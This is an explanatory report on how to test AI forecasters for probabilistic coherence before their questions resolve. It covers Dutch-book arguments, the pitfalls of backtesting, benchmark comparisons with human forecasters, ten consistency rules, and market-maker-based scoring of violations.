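# Probabilistic coherence tests for AI forecasters before questions resolve

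## What is a coherence test, and why use one before a question resolves?

A coherence test checks whether the probabilities a forecaster gives to related questions are consistent with each other. Suppose one of two parties must win an election, and a forecaster, asked about each party separately, gives both a 60% chance. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so we can tell the forecaster has made a mistake before the election and without knowing anything about politics. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that a trader could profit by betting against such a forecaster.

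Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election. By those forecasts, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins, and for the same ticket on the second. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets takes in $1.20, pays out $1 whichever party wins, and keeps 20 cents. If the forecaster had given each party 40% instead, the bettor could have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1. A coherence test is valid only if the logical relation it assumes holds, and this second trade assumes that one of the two parties must win. If a third party had a chance, the bettor could lose all 80 cents, and 40% for each of the first two might be a sensible pair of forecasts.

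In this report, a forecaster is any system that answers each question with a probability between 0 and 1, called a forecast. Most of the work described below concerns language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone records it as yes or no. A conditional question, such as whether prices will fall if a bill passes, resolves as void if the condition isn't met. A set of forecasts is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. No distribution could give each party in a two-party race a 60% chance of winning, because the two chances have to add up to 100%. A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at the forecaster's stated probabilities, that makes the bettor a profit whatever happens.

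In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds its test on this theorem. If some probability distribution produces the forecasts, every bet at those prices makes zero profit on average under that distribution, so no combination of bets can profit in every outcome. Conversely, if no distribution fits the forecasts, some combination of bets profits in every outcome. In the two-party case, the two forecasts form a point in a square. Coherent pairs lie on the diagonal where the two numbers add up to 1, and the point (0.6, 0.6) lies off it. The shortest way back to the diagonal lowers both numbers equally, so the bettor sells the same amount of each ticket. With more questions, the diagonal becomes a many-sided solid, but the argument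 is the same.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait until the questions resolve and compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.18. For comparison, answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

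The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If it believes 70%, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 70% and a worse 0.25 if it exaggerates to 90%. Many machine-learning papers instead count how often the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, and call that accuracy. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) object in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this count doesn't reward honest probabilities, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. From here on, accuracy means closeness to the outcomes under a proper score such as Brier's.

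Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which it gives 10% happen, and likewise for every other probability. The *Pitfalls* paper has an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster is of little use. One of 100 cardinals is about to become pope. A forecaster that gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Its calibration is worse (one success in five where it said 10%), but its forecasts are more useful and its Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

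Coherence cuts across both. The first forecaster's numbers add up to 100%. The second's, if "about 0.5%" means exactly 0.5%, add up to 97.5%, so a bettor could buy a ticket on every cardinal for 97.5 cents in all and collect a dollar. The better forecaster is, by a hair, the incoherent one. (Giving each outsider 0.526% would fix it.)

A forecaster can also be coherent but very inaccurate. This case is more serious, and it limits everything that follows, because coherence is necessary for a good forecaster but far from sufficient. A forecaster that gives the first party 100% and the second 0% is coherent, but if the second party wins, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible. The incoherent forecaster that gives each party 60% scores 0.26 whoever wins. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster that is certain all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No set of questions would reveal a contradiction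 in its forecasts.

### Why not just wait for the outcomes?

Many of the forecasts people most want take too long to resolve. A government choosing a policy now may care about its effects in 2050, but a score that arrives in 2050 is too late to help with the choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) observes that forecasting research has mostly stuck to short-range questions because scientists do not want to wait fifty years for a result.

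A backtest is a quicker alternative to waiting for questions to resolve. The researcher has the model forecast questions that have already resolved, as if from an earlier date. This tests forecasting only if the model gets no information from after that date, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways such information can reach it.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model with evidence that a test of resolved questions was compiled in 2025 could rule out "yes" without any information about her health, because only "no" could have resolved by then. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset from Halawi and colleagues (2024) had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in a benchmark from Tao and colleagues (2025) were trivial for a similar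 reason. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news stories have a different problem, because newspapers rarely report what didn't happen. Even weak classifiers got over 80% right on the yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues (2025) made this way.

Search can also leak later information, because forecasting systems usually read the news before they answer and a date limit on the search engine does not reliably keep that information out. Publishers update old pages without changing the date. Less obviously, the engine uses later data to rank old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although the date had no special meaning there until the Capitol riot of 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues cannot prove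 that later events shaped these rankings, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

Answers can also leak through the model's training data. Developers publish a training cutoff date for users' convenience, but they don't guarantee that the data stops there. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. It could have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October, but an outside observer can't distinguish a lucky guess from a leaked answer. The paper doesn't claim that leaks explain the good results in the literature, only that nobody can rule them out.

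Even when no answers leak, scores based on outcomes can mislead because the outcomes are correlated. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the presidency in 2024. A forecaster that treated one candidate's victory as certain, and answered everything else accordingly, would have been coherent and had roughly an even chance of beating every careful rival on the whole batch. Scores also depend on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One that has no insight into the rare events but cuts its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better.

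Live tests avoid the problem of leaked answers. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard that compares AI systems with people, uses only questions that are still open, so training data cannot contain the answers, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. But a leaderboard can only score forecasts on questions that have resolved, so its horizon is short.

### Where AI forecasters stand against people

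By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 on the institute's ForecastBench for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored better, at 0.081. A straight-line extrapolation predicted parity in late 2026.

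By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had closed or nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, with one from the start-up Cassi AI in front and others from xAI and Google DeepMind behind it. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute accounts for the intervening years with a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but its criticism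 is fair because the AI systems kept improving after the human baseline was set.

On its platform questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, beat that price. Parity on these questions may partly reflect forecasters staying close to a price they could all see.

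The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids a stale baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, with their forecasts hidden from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the record against the professionals of a bot team, more recently made up of the ten best bots. A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the humans did better.

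| Season | Bot team's score per question | Human lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result rests on 99 questions, and Metaculus warns against reading it as a tie because the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Four individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, although professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI finished first for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs took second and fifth place.

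These live comparisons deserve more weight than the earlier papers that claimed parity based on backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, treats those papers as inconclusive because of the leakage problem. Still, none of the live results covers the long-range questions. The fallback for such questions used to be comparing the machine's answer with that of a better human forecaster, but the live results suggest there may no longer be one.

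### Contradiction without an answer key

Three years earlier, when language models were still poor forecasters, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They argued that even when no human is good enough to judge a model's individual decisions, a human can often see that two of them contradict each other. In their clearest demonstration, a superhuman chess engine changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when they only rotated or mirrored the board.

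A coherence test pairs a relation between questions, which a person can verify by reading them, with the relation that must then hold between the true answers, and so between the forecasts. For example, Argentina cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever its real prospects. If the forecaster gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the test can't show whether the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both are wrong.

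Software engineers have long used a similar method to test programs when they have no independent record of what the output should be. They run the program on related inputs and compare the outputs. As in software testing, one violation shows that the forecaster has made a mistake, but even a thousand passes don't rule out that the next question would have exposed one. Fluri and colleagues accept that their tests will miss some errors, and prefer rules that always hold so that every violation is a real error.

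Researchers can also run these checks on questions that have already resolved, such as those about last year's elections. But real outcomes never contradict one another, so a model that had memorised them would show no incoherence at all, as Andrews and Sarkar note. Leaked answers can therefore make a coherence score look better than it should, as they can with a Brier score. The surest protection is to ask before anyone knows the answer.

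## Which rules of probability can be tested?

A coherence test can use any rule that every probability distribution obeys, if someone can write questions the rule applies to. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues test ten such rules, each on many tuples. A tuple is a concrete set of related questions, such as a question and its negation. In the formulas below, P, Q and R are events, F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives to P, and F(Q | P) is the probability it gives to Q given that P happens.

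All ten rules follow from counting possible futures. If there are ten equally likely futures, exactly one of which will happen, an event with a probability of 60% happens in six of them. Finer probabilities require more futures. Forecasts are coherent if we can assign events to futures so that every count matches the forecast probability.

### Negation and partitions

The negation check pairs an event with its opposite:

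F(P) + F(not P) = 1

Fluri and colleagues ask whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and then whether they will make up half or less. A forecaster that gives the first question 30% must give the second 70%. The wording has to be exact. If the second question had said "less than half", a Senate with 50 women among its 100 members would make both answers no, and the two probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

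A partition extends the same rule to more than two outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) define it as a set of events of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities add up to 100%. This rule is not among the ten, but it catches errors that negation misses. Suppose a forecaster gives the candidates in a three-way race a 50%, 30% and 30% chance of winning, and a 50%, 70% and 70% chance of losing. These forecasts pass the negation check for each candidate, but the chances of winning add up to 110%. If the list of candidates might be incomplete, the total can be less than 100% but not more.

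### Paraphrase, consequence and thresholds

If two questions describe the same event in different words, they must get the same probability:

F(P) = F(Q)

Fluri and colleagues ask whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports will fall below 50% by 2035, and then whether its contribution to worldwide banana exports will drop under 50% before 2035. If a forecaster gives the first question 20%, it must give the second 20% too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes this kind of check as a test of whether probabilities attach to events rather than to the wording used to describe them. The other rules depend on this one, because if the answer changes with the wording, there is no single F(P) for them to constrain. Perfect paraphrases are hard to write, however. Even in this example, some readers would take "by 2035" to include 2035 itself, which "before 2035" excludes.

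The consequence check applies when P cannot happen without Q:

F(P) ≤ F(Q)

Argentina's World Cup chances, from the previous section, are one example. Ordered thresholds are another, and they are easy to write for almost any quantity. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be larger than the first. Paleka and colleagues give a similar pair of questions about an epidemic of meningococcal disease, defined in one as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks and in the other as more than 10. Forecasts of 8% for the stricter definition and 12% for the looser one would be coherent, but the reverse would not. Deadlines work the same way, because anything that happens before 2028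 has also happened before 2030.

Fluri and colleagues also test forecasts of quantities. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall from one year to the next, and the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower. The forecaster answers these questions with a number of climbers or seconds, so the ten rules for probabilities don't cover these tests.

### Two events together

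Four of the checks combine two events. One of Paleka and colleagues' tuples asks whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028 (P), whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy by the same date (Q), and whether both will happen. Suppose the forecaster gives the American law 60% and the Canadian policy 50%. The "and" check limits the probability of both:

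max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q))

With these numbers, "both" must lie between 10% and 50%. The "or" check limits the probability that at least one happens:

max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q))

Here, "either" must lie between 60% and 100%.

The ten futures show where the limits come from. The American law passes in six and the Canadian policy in five. The overlap is greatest when all five futures with the Canadian policy are among the six with the American law. Both then happen in five futures, and at least one happens in six. Some overlap is unavoidable, because six and five make eleven and there are only ten futures, so at least one future must contain both. When the overlap is smallest, both happen in one future and at least one happens in all ten.

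Neither range can be narrowed by logic alone, because each of these arrangements is possible. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives the correct overlap, 30%, only if the two events are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. The overlap is larger if a single AI disaster would push both governments to act, and smaller if Canada would act mainly to make up for American inaction. A tester who knew which was the case could narrow the ranges, but the test would then rely on knowledge of politics as well as logic.

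The range is narrower when the forecaster is more confident. Its width is the distance between the more extreme forecast and the nearer of 0% and 100%. Both ranges above are 40 points wide because the 60% forecast is 40 points from 100%. If the forecaster gave the American law a 95% chance, the forecast for "both" would have to lie between 45% and 50%, and a small error could break the rule.

The and-or check ties the two answers together:

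F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q)

The probabilities of the American and Canadian events must add up to the same total as the probabilities of "both" and "either", because each sum counts futures with both events twice and futures with only one event once. If a forecaster gives the two events 60% and 50%, its answers for "both" and "either" must add up to 110%. A forecaster that gives 30% to "both" and 70% to "either" passes the "and" check and the "or" check but fails this one, because those answers add up to only 100%.

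The "but" check takes its name from a question of the form "Q but not P", such as whether Canada will implement its policy but the United States will pass no law:

F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P)

The two events on the right can never happen together, so their probabilities add. If the American law has a 60% chance and "Canada but not the United States" has a 20% chance, then "either" must have an 80% chance. Andrews and Sarkar found a violation of the same principle in a model's forecasts of a stock's return on a given day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 40% to a return between −1 and 0 and 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, for a total of 78.33%. When asked directly about a return between −1 and 1, it gave 81.67%.

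### Conditional questions

The conditional check multiplies two probabilities:

F(P) × F(Q | P) = F(P and Q)

Suppose the forecaster gives the American law a 60% chance of passing, and the Canadian policy a 50% chance if the American law passes. The law passes in six of the ten futures, and Canada adopts its policy in three of those six, so the probability of both must be 30%.

This rule isn't as obvious as the others, partly because the conditional question resolves as void if the American law never passes. A bettor can still exploit a violation. Say the forecaster gives 40% to "both" instead of 30%. The bettor sells it a $1 ticket on "both" for 40 cents, buys a conditional ticket for 50 cents, with a refund if the question is void, and buys half a ticket on the American law for 30 cents. The bettor has now spent 40 cents more than it took in. One of three things then happens:

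- If both events happen, the bettor collects $1.50 from the tickets it bought and pays out $1 on the one it sold.
- If only the American law passes, the half ticket pays 50 cents.
- If the American law fails, the bettor gets its 50 cents back on the void question.

In every case it receives 50 cents, which leaves a profit of 10 cents.

The double conditional check adds a third event:

F(P) × F(Q | P) × F(R | P and Q) = F(P and Q and R)

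Suppose a forecaster gives an American AI law a 60% chance of passing, Canada a 50% chance of following if it passes, and Mexico a 50% chance of following if the other two have acted. The forecaster must then give all three together a 15% chance. Errors in the first three answers compound, so if each were ten points higher, their product would be about 25%.

The expected evidence check combines two opposite conditions:

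F(P) = F(P | Q) × F(Q) + F(P | not Q) × (1 − F(Q))

In Paleka and colleagues' example, P is the global space industry earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Q is the Democrats gaining a majority in the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterm elections. The forecaster estimates the probability of each event, and the probability of P with and without a Democratic majority. Suppose it gives the Democrats a 30% chance, and gives P an 80% chance if they win and 20% if they don't. Out of 100 futures, the Democrats win in 30, and the industry passes $1 trillion in 24 of those. It also passes $1 trillion in 14 of the 70 futures where they don't win. That makes 38 in total, so to be coherent the forecast for P must be 38%. Whatever chance the Democrats have, the forecast for P must be between 20% and 80%, because it is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts.

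Fluri and colleagues had earlier tested conditional forecasts with Bayes' rule:

F(P | Q) × F(Q) = F(Q | P) × F(P)

The Bayes test follows from the conditional check, since both sides of its equation must equal the probability that P and Q both happen, but it doesn't require a forecast of that probability. Paleka and colleagues include no separate check for updating on evidence, reasoning that their three conditional checks already cover conditional probabilities. However, those checks compare forecasts made under a supposition. A model whose forecasts are coherent when it supposes that Q happens might still forecast differently when it is told that Q has happened.

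### Exact rules and rules with room for error

Seven of the ten rules are equalities, and the other three (consequence, "and" and "or") are inequalities. If a set of forecasts satisfies an equality, changing any one forecast will normally break it. But two errors can cancel out. For example, if the true probability of an event is 80%, a forecaster that gives 50% to both the event and its opposite passes the negation check.

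Tests based on inequalities miss more errors than tests based on equations. Suppose a candidate has a 45% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 30% chance of winning by at least 5%. A forecaster that answers 90% and 30% is badly wrong about the first question but still passes, because the test only requires the first probability to be at least as high as the second.

A forecaster that picks every probability at random between 0 and 100% passes the consequence check half the time and the "and" and "or" checks one time in six each, but it almost never satisfies an equality exactly. It is less likely to pass by chance when a chain of thresholds is longer. The probabilities for four thresholds can come out in 24 possible orders, only one of which is right, so the random forecaster passes about one time in 24.

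Researchers' scoring reflects this difference. Yuan and colleagues penalise forecasts for an event and its opposite if they add up to more or less than 1, but penalise forecasts for a chain of thresholds only where they are out of order. Raw pass rates for different checks therefore aren't comparable. A model that passes consequence checks more often than and-or checks may be no better at implication than at addition, because consequence checks are easier to pass by accident.

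### A forecaster that always answers 50%

Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster could pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks by answering 50% to every question. That strategy actually passes seven of the ten checks. The last column of the table shows which other constant answers would pass each check.

| Check | With 0.5 as every answer | Result | Constant answers that pass |
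|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass | Only 0.5 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass | Any |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | Any |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass | Any |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass | Any |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | Pass | Any |
| But | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, should be 0.5 | Fail | Only 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, should be 0.5 | Fail | Only 0 or 1 |
| Double conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, should be 0.5 | Fail | Only 0 or 1 |
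| Expected evidence | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass | Any |

The constant forecaster passes the "and", "or" and and-or checks because 50% for P, for Q, for both and for either could all be correct if P and Q always happened together. But then "Q but not P" would be impossible, and Q would be certain given P. The forecaster gives 50% to both, so it fails the "but" and conditional checks. It passes the expected evidence check because its answers there could all be correct if Q made no difference to the probability of P, which can't be true if the two always happen together. Each check covers only a small set of questions, so it can't detect when answers that pass different checks are incompatible.

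Testing Bayes' rule doesn't catch this forecaster either, because giving the same probability for every question satisfies the rule. The conditional check is stricter because it uses the forecaster's direct estimate of the probability that both events happen.

The number of checks passed is also a poor measure of coherence. A forecaster that answers 0 to every question passes nine of the ten checks and fails only negation, even though an event and its opposite can't both be impossible. Negation and "but" together rule out any forecaster that gives the same answer to every question, because that answer would have to be 0.5 to pass negation and 0 to pass "but".

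The ten rules don't strictly require any knowledge of the world, although Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be difficult without a consistent model of it. Their expectation is plausible for a language model that answers each question separately. But a forecaster could treat every simple question as an independent coin flip and work out the combinations correctly. It would give 50% each to P and Q, 25% to both, 75% to either, 25% to "Q but not P", 50% to Q given P, and 12.5% to three events together. It would pass all ten checks with no knowledge except how to read the logic of a question. A partition can expose this forecaster, because if it gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning, their chances add up to 150%.

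## How is the violation of a single rule scored?

A language model's forecasts rarely satisfy an equality exactly, so a tester has to decide how serious each violation is. The simplest measure is the gap between the two sides of the equality. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the total is 110% instead of 100%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. Paleka and colleagues use two other scores. Their arbitrage metric is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Their frequentist metric compares the gap with the random error of an imaginary forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulation.

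### What is wrong with the raw gap

Equal gaps can come from very different errors. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%. The total is 90%, so the gap is again 0.1. But the 89% implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is 11 times the forecaster's direct answer of 1%. For the forecaster that answered 50% and 60%, the implied chance is 50% and the direct answer is 60%, only 1.2 times as high. Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive to treat these errors as equally bad, and they criticise Fluri and colleagues' earlier scores, most of which were linear in the gap, for doing so.

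Raw gaps from different checks are also hard to compare. The gap in a negation check can't exceed 1, but the gap in an and-or check can reach 2, if the forecaster gives 0% to each of two events but 100% to both happening and 100% to at least one happening. Fluri and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, but each check still had its own formula, so it was unclear whether 0.3 on one check was as bad as 0.3 on another.

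A useful score must also tolerate noise. An election model might give a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next because the random seed changed. The two answers are strictly incoherent, but the difference is too small to justify rejecting the model. Paleka and colleagues therefore want a score that rises smoothly from zero as the violation grows.

### A market maker whose prices move

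At fixed prices, the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book has no limit, so it can't serve as a score by itself. The bettor who made 20 cents on a pair of election tickets could have sold a million pairs, and could also sell a million pairs to a forecaster whose probabilities add up to only 100.1%. One remedy is to limit the stakes, as the linear-programming measures for whole sets of forecasts do. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move as the trader buys or sells.

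They use a logarithmic market maker, an automatic dealer that Hanson (2007) describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The dealer is always willing to trade, and its opening price for each question is the forecast. A trader can move the price to any new value, and when the question resolves the trader receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. If the trader moves the price from F to p, the gain in dollars is:

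log(p) − log(F) if the answer is yes

log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if the answer is no

The logarithms are natural ones. A subsidy parameter multiplies every gain, and Paleka and colleagues set it to $1.

Suppose a trader moves a price from 50% to 60%. If the answer is yes, the trader gains log(0.6) − log(0.5), or 18.2 cents. If it is no, the trader loses 22.3 cents. This is equivalent to buying about 0.41 of a $1 ticket for 22.3 cents, an average price of 55 cents per ticket. The price rises from 50 to 60 cents per ticket during the purchase, so the trader can't repeat a good bet forever. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the dealer's maximum loss as b log n, where b is the subsidy parameter and n is the number of outcomes. That is 69 cents for a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%.

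The arbitrage metric applies this to all the questions in a tuple at once. The trader picks a new price for each question and adds up the gains and losses in every combination of answers that logic allows. The worst of these totals is the guaranteed profit, and the score V is the largest guaranteed profit the trader can achieve:

V = max over new prices (min over possible outcomes (sum of the gains on all questions))

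A conditional question that resolves as void contributes nothing to the sum.

If the forecasts are coherent, V is zero. The trader can get zero by leaving the prices alone, and can't guarantee more, because under a proper scoring rule the trader loses money on average by changing any price if the forecasts are right. If the forecasts are incoherent, V is above zero, because a small enough Dutch book barely moves the prices and so still makes a profit.

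### The score for an event and its opposite

The negation check is simple enough to solve by hand. Let a = F(P) and b = F(not P). The trader's final prices should add up to 1, because otherwise the trader could still make a profit. So the trader moves the price of P to some value p and the price of "not P" to 1 − p.

If P happens, the question about P resolves yes and the question about "not P" resolves no. The trader gains log(p) − log(a) on one and log(p) − log(1 − b) on the other, for a total of:

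2 log(p) − log(a(1 − b))

If P doesn't happen, the total is:

2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b)

Raising p increases the total if P happens and reduces it if P doesn't. The smaller total is therefore as large as possible where the two are equal, which happens when:

p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

Call the two square roots on the right x and y. Then p = x / (x + y). Putting this into the first total gives 2 log(x / (x + y)) − 2 log(x), which simplifies to −2 log(x + y). In full:

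V = −2 log( √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(not P)) )

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, x is 0.447 and y is 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The trader moves the two prices to 44.9% and 55.1%. If P happens, the trader loses 10.7 cents on the question about P and gains 11.7 cents on the other. If P doesn't happen, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the question about P and loses 8.6 cents on the other. Either way, the profit is about one cent.

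For forecasts of 89% and 1%, x is 0.939, y is 0.033, and V is about 0.057. On the arbitrage metric, this error is more than five times as large as the other, although the raw gap is the same.

### Paraphrases and conditional questions

A paraphrase check works in the same way, because an answer about "not P" is already an indirect answer about P. Replace 1 − F(not P) in the formula with F(Q), the forecast for the reworded question, and the result is the paraphrase score:

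V = −2 log( √(F(P)F(Q)) + √((1 − F(P))(1 − F(Q))) )

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that assigns 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to the other. A trader who moves both prices to the same value, anywhere between 52.9% and 57.6%, makes a profit whatever happens. The guaranteed profit is largest at 55.5%, where it is 9.5 cents.

The best price has a simple description in terms of odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so 70% means odds of 2.33 and 40% means odds of 0.67. The trader's price has odds of 1.25, the square root of their product. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary average:

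log-odds of the new price = (log-odds of F(P) + log-odds of F(Q)) / 2

With more than two wordings, the trader averages the log-odds of all the answers. The result is close to a plain average when the forecasts are moderate (55.5% instead of 55% in this example), but a forecast near 0% or 100% pulls it further toward that extreme. If one wording gets 50% and the other 99%, the plain average is 74.5%, but the trader moves both prices to about 91%.

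*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves a general version of this result. For a wide class of proper scoring rules, there is a way to combine several forecasts of the same event that scores better on average than picking one at random. The average improvement is the same in every outcome, and it is zero only if the forecasts already agree.

The conditional check involves three prices. Suppose a forecaster gives an American AI law a 50% chance of passing, a Canadian policy a 50% chance if the American law passes, and both a 40% chance. The first two answers imply a 25% chance of both. Three outcomes are possible, since the Canadian question is void if the American law fails. Setting the trader's total gain equal in all three gives new prices of 54.7% for the American law, 58.6% for the Canadian policy given the law, and 32.0% for both. These prices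 are coherent because 54.7% of 58.6% is 32.0%. The table gives the trader's gains in cents.

| Outcome | American law | Canada, given the law | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | +8.97 | +15.83 | −22.20 | +2.6 |
| Only the American law passes | +8.97 | −18.82 | +12.46 | +2.6 |
| The American law fails | −9.85 | 0 (void) | +12.46 | +2.6 |

The score is therefore about 0.026. The trader has changed all three forecasts without knowing which was wrong.

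Paleka and colleagues' formula for this check is:

V = −2 log( √(F(P)F(Q | P)F(P and Q)) + √((1 − F(P)F(Q | P))(1 − F(P and Q))) )

They note that the score can't be read as a disagreement between two estimates of P, but it can be read as one between two estimates of the probability of P and Q both being true. It is the paraphrase formula applied to F(P)F(Q | P), here 25%, and F(P and Q), here 40%. The new price of 32.0% is the log-odds average of the two.

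For most of the other checks the algebra is unwieldy, so Paleka and colleagues solve them numerically. Their program starts with the forecasts as prices and adjusts all the prices in small steps. At each step it solves a set of linear equations to find the direction in which the trader's profit grows at the same rate in every possible outcome. It stops when the equations no longer have a unique solution, because the prices are then coherent. In the negation check, this happens when the two prices add up to 1.

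These equations require as many possible outcomes as questions. The seven equality checks meet this requirement, but the three inequality checks each have one outcome too many. The consequence check is still easy to solve. If P can't happen without Q but the forecaster gives P the higher probability, the trader sells P and buys Q until their prices are equal, as in a paraphrase check. In the extra outcome, Q happens without P and both bets win. The appendix doesn't explain how the method handles the "and" and "or" checks.

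Operators of real prediction markets face a larger version of this problem when they offer bets on many connected events. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) proposes a market maker that periodically adjusts its prices to make them coherent, so that traders can't make this kind of risk-free profit.

### A forecaster that counts simulated futures

The frequentist metric is based on random error instead of betting. A forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world could answer a question by running the simulator n times and reporting the fraction of runs in which the event happened. Its answers would be slightly off by chance, just as 400 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 200 heads. If the true probability is T, the standard deviation of the error is √(T(1 − T)/n). With 400 runs, that is 2.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and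 0.5 points for one with a 1% chance.

Suppose this forecaster answers a question and its negation from separate runs. The two true probabilities add up to 1, so the amount by which the forecasts miss 1 is just the sum of the two errors. Paleka and colleagues assume that the errors are independent, which means their variances add. Writing σ for 1/√n, the standard deviation of the gap is:

σ √( T(P)(1 − T(P)) + T(not P)(1 − T(not P)) )

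Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the forecasts stand in for them. Dividing the gap by the square root gives the negation score:

v = |F(P) + F(not P) − 1| / √( F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(not P)(1 − F(not P)) + 0.001 )

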